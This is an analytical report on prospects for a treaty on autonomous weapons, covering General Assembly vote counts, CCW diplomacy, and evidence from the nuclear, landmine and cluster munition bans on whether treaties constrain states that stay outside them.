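If 98 states, just over half of the Assembly's 193 members, voted for a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, it would pass with up to 49 votes against, even if the other 46 states all abstained. When the Assembly approved the nuclear talks in December 2016, 113 states voted in favour, enough to pass with up to 56 votes against, and only 35 states voted against.

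The 76 states that were ready to negotiate on the experts' text would be a weaker base. On their own, they could outvote 38 opponents, the number of states that opposed the nuclear talks in the First Committee in 2016. If all 130 states that Stop Killer Robots counts as favouring a binding treaty voted for the mandate, it would take more than 65 votes against to block it. Even the TPNW draws less opposition than that. In December 2025, 45 states voted against the Assembly's annual resolution urging countries to join it, and 119 voted in favour.

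The numbers therefore look achievable, but only if governments vote in New York for what they have supported in Geneva. In their joint statement of September 2025, Brazil and its partners said they were ready for negotiations "within the CCW". A year later they promised to work with all delegations towards a consensus outcome. Ministers and UN officials also favoured the CCW. At a forum in New York in September 2026, they called for negotiations to begin at its Review Conference, according to the Future of Life Institute.

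A government can support a protocol in the CCW at little risk, because it and its allies can still object if the talks go badly. If it voted for an Assembly mandate, it would be going ahead without the United States and Russia and accepting that other countries might outvote it on the text. Some governments also want the military powers to help write the rules. In late 2024 Article 36 found that states ranged from the "cautious to the extremely resistant" about taking any discussions outside the CCW.

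### Who would stay away this time?

NATO's members, nearly all of which stayed away from the TPNW negotiations, would probably split over autonomous weapons. Belgium was one of the seven countries that proposed negotiations in November. The Netherlands, which cast the only vote against the TPNW in 2017, chaired the CCW's group of experts. When the Assembly voted on the resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025, the United States was the only NATO member to vote against it, and Poland and Türkiye were the only NATO members to abstain.

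The nuclear-armed states would probably split as well. Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the 2025 resolution and China abstained, but Britain, France, India and Pakistan did neither. Those four would not necessarily all support a treaty. Britain resisted binding rules in November, and Human Rights Watch says India is among the countries that have repeatedly blocked negotiations in the CCW. France's proposal for a partly binding document suggests that it might at least attend negotiations, if only to influence the wording.

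European support has also become less active. Stop Killer Robots published lists of co-sponsors with its reports on the First Committee. They include fifteen NATO members for 2023, among them Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, but only three for 2024 (Belgium, Croatia and Norway) and one for 2025 (Belgium). Most of those that stopped co-sponsoring still voted for the resolutions or at least did not oppose them. The war in Ukraine may be part of the reason for the decline. Article 36 thought that worries about armed conflict could explain where some of the abstentions in 2024 came from.

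A conference called by the Assembly would therefore probably attract more military powers than the TPNW talks did, though Russia, Israel and the United States might well stay away. Smaller NATO countries could take part without giving up an ally's protection, because no alliance depends on autonomous weapons as NATO depends on nuclear ones. They would still have to consider how the United States would react, and whether they could keep operating alongside American forces that use weapons the treaty forbids.

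### Leave now, or wait until 2028?

The clearest call to leave the CCW has come from the Future of Life Institute. On 21 November its chair, the physicist Max Tegmark, urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". Beatrice Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons when states adopted the TPNW, and now runs the advocacy group Lex International. She complained that the CCW was "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

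Officials and diplomats were more positive. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", though she conceded that the secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a legally binding one. Negotiators told NPR that it was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still work. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, was less satisfied, saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". But Brazil and the other six sponsors let the decision pass, though any of them could have blocked it. They would find it awkward to open a rival process straight away after accepting two more years in the CCW.

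Rauf thinks the states most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to leave the CCW, but he expects them to see what the experts achieve in 2027 and 2028 before deciding whether to start something like the Oslo talks on cluster munitions. That gives Russia and the United States a reason to allow just enough progress to keep the others in Geneva. Article 36 had already warned in 2024 that the CCW's members could go on renewing their discussions indefinitely. It also predicted that little of the experts' useful work would survive the search for consensus, which was too pessimistic about the September text but more accurate about November.

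States have already missed the 2026 deadline for concluding a treaty that Guterres and the president of the Red Cross called for in 2023. Negotiations have not yet begun, and Guterres leaves office at the end of this year.

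## Would such a treaty change the conduct of states that stay out?

A treaty on autonomous weapons would not bind Russia or the United States if they refused to join. Campaigners expect it to influence both countries anyway by stigmatising the weapons, so that they seem illegitimate and having or using them brings political, financial or reputational harm. Several things have to happen for this to work, and each should leave evidence.

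| Step | What should happen | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of legitimacy | People object to the weapon itself, whoever owns it | Opinion turns against the weapon, partly because of the ban |
| Pressure on allies | Partners of the armed states join the treaty or stop helping with the weapon | Allies ratify, or refuse to host the weapon or plan for its use |
| Pressure on companies | Investors and banks avoid the makers | Investors cite the treaty, and firms pay more for capital or drop the work |
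| Pressure from voters | Citizens want their government to join | Support survives the government's counter-arguments and affects policy |
| Cost to the armed states | Keeping the weapon becomes harder to justify | Arsenals, programmes or use shrink compared with what would have happened anyway |

Nobody can observe how many weapons states would have built without a treaty. An arsenal might grow and still be smaller than it would otherwise have been, and a state might give up a weapon for reasons unrelated to a ban. The best guide is what governments and companies were already doing before the ban and the reasons they gave afterwards.

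### Allies and arsenals since 2017

No nuclear-armed or umbrella state has joined the TPNW, and many have moved further away from it. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) found that in 2025 all 33 umbrella states assisted or encouraged nuclear armament in ways the treaty forbids its members. Many of these states have taken a larger part in nuclear strike exercises since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Finland and Sweden used to support nuclear disarmament from outside any alliance, but Tytti Erasto of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) told DW (2026) that their nuclear policies had changed drastically since the invasion and their entry into NATO. Germany and other European states have also sought nuclear-sharing arrangements with France and Britain, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened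 escalation risks* (2026).

The number of usable warheads reached a low of 9,272 in 2017, when states adopted the treaty, and has risen every year since, according to Norwegian People's Aid. It reached 9,745 in early 2026, an increase of about 5 per cent. The total including retired warheads fell in 2025 only because Russia and the United States dismantled old ones. In March 2026 France announced that it would enlarge its arsenal for the first time in decades.

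The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent $119 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, 19 per cent more than in 2024 (Le Poidevin, *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals, campaign group says*, 2026). All nine spent more than the year before, and the United States alone spent $69.2 billion, according to AFP's *Global nuclear weapons spending hit record high in 2025* (2026).

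The treaty may have had some effect despite these figures, since the war in Ukraine, China's build-up and the expiry in February 2026 of the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons all worked against restraint. But any effect was too small to offset them. Norwegian People's Aid argues that such treaties need time, and that the TPNW's membership has grown much as that of the Biological Weapons Convention and the NPT did. The comparison with the NPT is less encouraging than it looks, because the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain belonged to that treaty from the start.

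### Banks and pension funds

At first, the evidence from the financial world was more encouraging for campaigners. The Dutch peace organisation PAX tracks institutions that restrict investment in companies making nuclear weapons, and its *Moving Away from Mass Destruction* (2023) listed 109. There were 35 in 2014, according to Altiorem's summary of the same title. Of the 109, 55 excluded every producer from all their financial products. The rest left gaps, for instance by exempting funds that track a stock index.

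Over a similar period, the number of institutions with money in these companies fell from 287 to 260. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US security organisation, presented this as a sign that nuclear weapons were "becoming toxic assets". But PAX and ICAN's *Investing in the Arms Race*, published in April 2026, counted 301 institutions with significant links to the companies between January 2023 and September 2025. They held more than $709 billion in shares and bonds, over $195 billion more than in the previous count. Rising share prices may explain part of that increase.

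The exclusions that remain are also hard to credit to the treaty. Norway's sovereign wealth fund bars 14 companies because of their work on nuclear weapons, according to ICAN's (2026) submission to a commission reviewing the fund's ethical rules. Eight of the 14 decisions date from before 2017, and five of those from January 2006. One of the later decisions, against L3Harris in 2024, came after the company bought a rocket-engine maker that the fund had excluded in 2007. The fund's ethics council based its advice on what each company did, such as Airbus's work on French nuclear missiles. Norway has not joined the TPNW, and even ICAN appealed to humanitarian law, human rights and the NPT, mentioning the TPNW only when describing its own work.

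In the same submission, ICAN observed that the arms industry was making record profits and "has not lacked capital". ICAN meant that the industry could manage without Norway's money. But if so, the exclusions have not made nuclear weapons noticeably harder to finance.

Some investors are now relaxing their rules. In October 2026 the Norwegian commission proposed letting the Oil Fund invest in some companies tied to nuclear weapons, and critics reacted furiously (*Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm*, Norway's News in English, 2026). Denmark's largest pension fund, PFA, has stopped blacklisting nuclear weapon makers (*$125B Danish Pension Removes Defense Stocks From Blacklist*, Chief Investment Officer). PFA said the world had changed since Russia invaded Ukraine.

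Another Danish fund, AkademikerPension, readmitted nine companies linked to nuclear weapons in Europe while excluding four others over their possible role in US and Chinese programmes, according to IPE's *Defence companies are booming, making it harder for investors to justify exclusions*. The fund seems to have judged which countries' weapons it could accept, whereas a stigma on the weapon itself would apply to French missiles as much as to Chinese ones.

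### What voters want, and on what conditions

People object to some weapons more than others, and not only because of how many people they kill. *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, from Peace Research Center Prague, describes an experiment in which David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin asked Americans to judge military strikes that differed in civilian casualties, effectiveness and type of weapon. The type of weapon mattered even when casualties and effectiveness were the same. Such stigma could help a treaty, but the experiment does not show that a treaty can create it.

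Support for the TPNW itself can be fragile. Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022) surveyed 1,219 Americans for *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*. A control group read no criticism of the treaty. Three other groups each read one of the US government's arguments: that the country needs nuclear weapons to protect itself against other nuclear powers, that the ban would undermine the NPT, or that the ban's verification and enforcement are weak. A fifth group received a cue about the views of a social group.

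Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis of a survey experiment on American support for joining the nuclear ban treaty and confirmed the main results. The argument about verification cut support by 19.1 percentage points, the one about security by 17, and the social cue by 10.4. The argument about the NPT cut it by 8.4 points, but with a standard error of 4.4 points, that effect could be due to chance. In the control group, 72 per cent of women and 58 per cent of men favoured joining. The messages had little effect on how people felt about nuclear weapons themselves, so it seems that many Americans can dislike the weapons and still change their minds about the treaty.

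Japanese opinion proved firmer in a similar experiment. *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Baron, Gibbons and Herzog, 2020) found that neither policy arguments nor social pressure turned people against joining. About 75 per cent of its 1,333 respondents were in favour. A February 2025 poll of 2,000 people by the University of Tokyo's ROLES project found only about half in favour, but its respondents could also choose a neutral answer. Japan's government has nevertheless stayed out of the treaty.

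When asked how their country might join the nuclear ban treaty, Dutch voters most often favoured joining together with nuclear-armed states, and over half rejected the option of joining regardless of what other states do, according to Militaire Spectator's *Dutch public and nuclear disarmament*. Such support can do little to bring the nuclear powers in, because it depends on their joining too.

### The nuclear powers' objections

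The arguments the Americans read resembled those the nuclear powers have made since 2016. The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT have jointly vowed never to join the ban, arguing that it ignores the threats that lead governments to rely on nuclear deterrence. ICAN replies that deterrence requires being ready to commit mass slaughter and encourages nuclear threats and arms races.

During the 2016 debate, Britain's ambassador said that the states pressing for a ban, unlike those opposing it, had no security concerns. Mines Action Canada replied that all states have them, and that the effects of a nuclear explosion would cross borders. This is a good reason for other countries to have a say, but it does not address a government's fear of disarming alone.

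The claim that the TPNW damages the NPT is weaker, because it preserves nuclear safeguards and the NPT's review conferences had begun to fail before states adopted the TPNW. Karim Haggag, SIPRI's director, expects the modernisation of nuclear forces and plans for new deployments to undermine the NPT's legitimacy further.

The objection about verification is harder for supporters to answer, because the nuclear ban treaty leaves its parties to arrange much of the checking later. Supporters can fairly say that the arrangements will depend on which state disarms and what weapons it has, but a government will still want to know them before it decides whether to trust its rivals.

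### Landmines and cluster munitions outside the treaties

The landmine and cluster munition treaties are older than the nuclear ban treaty, and the great powers depend less on those weapons than on nuclear ones. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argued that the landmine treaty changed what governments expected of one another, including those outside it. The usual example is the United States, which never joined but stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992 and used almost none for decades after the 1991 Gulf War. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, stopped producing them in 2016, after political opposition had made export approvals hard to obtain.

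The United States halted mine exports five years before the Mine Ban Treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused the halt. The campaign that led to the treaty may have helped, or the US military may have needed mines less. Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* describes landmines and cluster munitions as weapons that once seemed indispensable and that states now widely reject. The treaty's effect on members is easier to establish, since 94 of them have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic.

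Recent wars have weakened the norm. The clinic reports widespread use of cluster munitions and antipersonnel mines, including in Ukraine. The United States began sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approved sending antipersonnel mines in 2024. In 2025 and 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty, and Lithuania also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Ukraine suspended its operation of the Mine Ban Treaty in July 2025, which the clinic considers unlawful. All six governments cited national security.

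All five countries that withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty border Russia, their most likely enemy, which never joined and has laid mines across Ukraine. The Harvard clinic argues that a ban can serve security by keeping a weapon out of an enemy's arsenal, but it can do so only if the enemy complies. The treaty has not collapsed, since more than 150 states remain in it, but the withdrawals suggest that a norm against a weapon is weakest among governments that expect to need it soon.

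### Would autonomous weapons be any easier?

Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, argues that autonomy is harder to give up than blinding lasers, landmines or cluster munitions. Blinding lasers had few uses, and armies could partly replace landmines and cluster munitions with other weapons. Autonomy promises advantages across many kinds of weapon. One person could operate dozens or hundreds of drones, which would keep working when the enemy jammed their radio links and would react without waiting for a distant operator. Blanchard, in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, adds that cheap autonomous weapons are expendable and can make up for a shortage of soldiers. He says their use in Ukraine is already causing casualties every day.

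Critics can therefore argue that a ban would restrain only the states that obey it. If Poland joined and Russia did not, Polish forces might be at a disadvantage in the kind of war that led Poland to leave the landmine treaty. The two-tier approach would reduce the problem, but members would still have to give up systems that target people while facing an army that kept them.

Financial pressure would also be harder to target. PAX and ICAN can name 25 companies that help build nuclear weapons. The main innovators in autonomy are technology companies and universities, as Sauer points out, and anyone who has the software can copy it at almost no cost. An investor could avoid a company that sells drones for attacking people, but would find it much harder to avoid every supplier of image-recognition software. Still, investors don't have to wait for a treaty. An earlier committee on the ethics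 of Norway's fund had already mentioned lethal autonomous weapons alongside mines and cluster munitions, according to Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Norway's Ethical Recommendations*.

A separate treaty might also create two rival sets of rules and draw attention away from the CCW, where the main military powers take part. If a majority of states banned attacks on people by autonomous weapons while the CCW produced guidelines that allowed them under certain conditions, an army outside the treaty could follow the looser rules and still claim to meet an international standard. Landmines are a reassuring precedent, because China, Russia and the United States have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty but are still bound by a CCW protocol that restricts the use of mines.

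Supporters reply that early bans are easier. It is too late for an early ban on autonomy in general, but states may still have time to forbid particular uses, such as attacks on people, before these become routine. Project Ploughshares considers it possible to identify dangerous uses in advance, though it notes that preventive bans are rare.

The treaty may have its best chance of affecting outsiders through their allies and suppliers. If several NATO countries joined, they could refuse to buy, supply parts for or help operate the systems it prohibits. An American manufacturer that wanted to sell to those countries would have a commercial reason to keep a person in control of its weapons. This would work only if the treaty attracted members whose cooperation and business the military powers wanted. The TPNW has had little chance to exert this pressure because it lacks such members.

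### A weaker text or a declaration

Governments could instead accept a weaker agreement that more of the military powers would support. The instrument that the CCW's experts are to produce by 2028 might be one. It could contain only what Russia and the United States would accept, but they would then find it harder to dismiss. Blanchard criticises a "ban or bust" debate that treats a binding treaty as the only success. He argues that political declarations, or guidance on how existing law applies, can influence behaviour and prepare the way for later law. He acknowledges that some policymakers fear a modest agreement would rule out a stronger one.

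Project Ploughshares found that less restrictive agreements had preceded all six disarmament and arms control treaties it examined, including the TPNW and the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The CCW's 1980 protocol on mines had limited support and poor compliance, and at first looked like a failure, but it helped prepare for the later ban. This history is encouraging for supporters of a gradual approach, but because it covers only treaties that succeeded, it cannot show how often a weak agreement led to nothing more.

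A non-binding declaration can attract states that refuse to join treaties. After the CCW failed in 2016 to address the bombing and shelling of towns, Ireland hosted talks on a political declaration about it. The United States, which belongs to neither the landmine nor the cluster munition treaty, endorsed the declaration in 2022. The Harvard clinic counts it among the achievements of humanitarian disarmament, but also reports that explosive weapons have caused massive harm in towns and cities in recent wars.

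An agreement on autonomous weapons that includes the military powers would be most useful where those powers have their own reasons for restraint. Sauer argues that they do, because very fast autonomous systems could escalate a crisis and because the technology will spread to their enemies. By 2021, 38 countries and several armed groups already had armed drones. Rivals might therefore agree on ways to prevent accidental attacks without accepting that the weapons are illegitimate. They have much less reason to give up using autonomous weapons against people, so campaigners who want that prohibition would probably have to seek it in a treaty adopted by vote.
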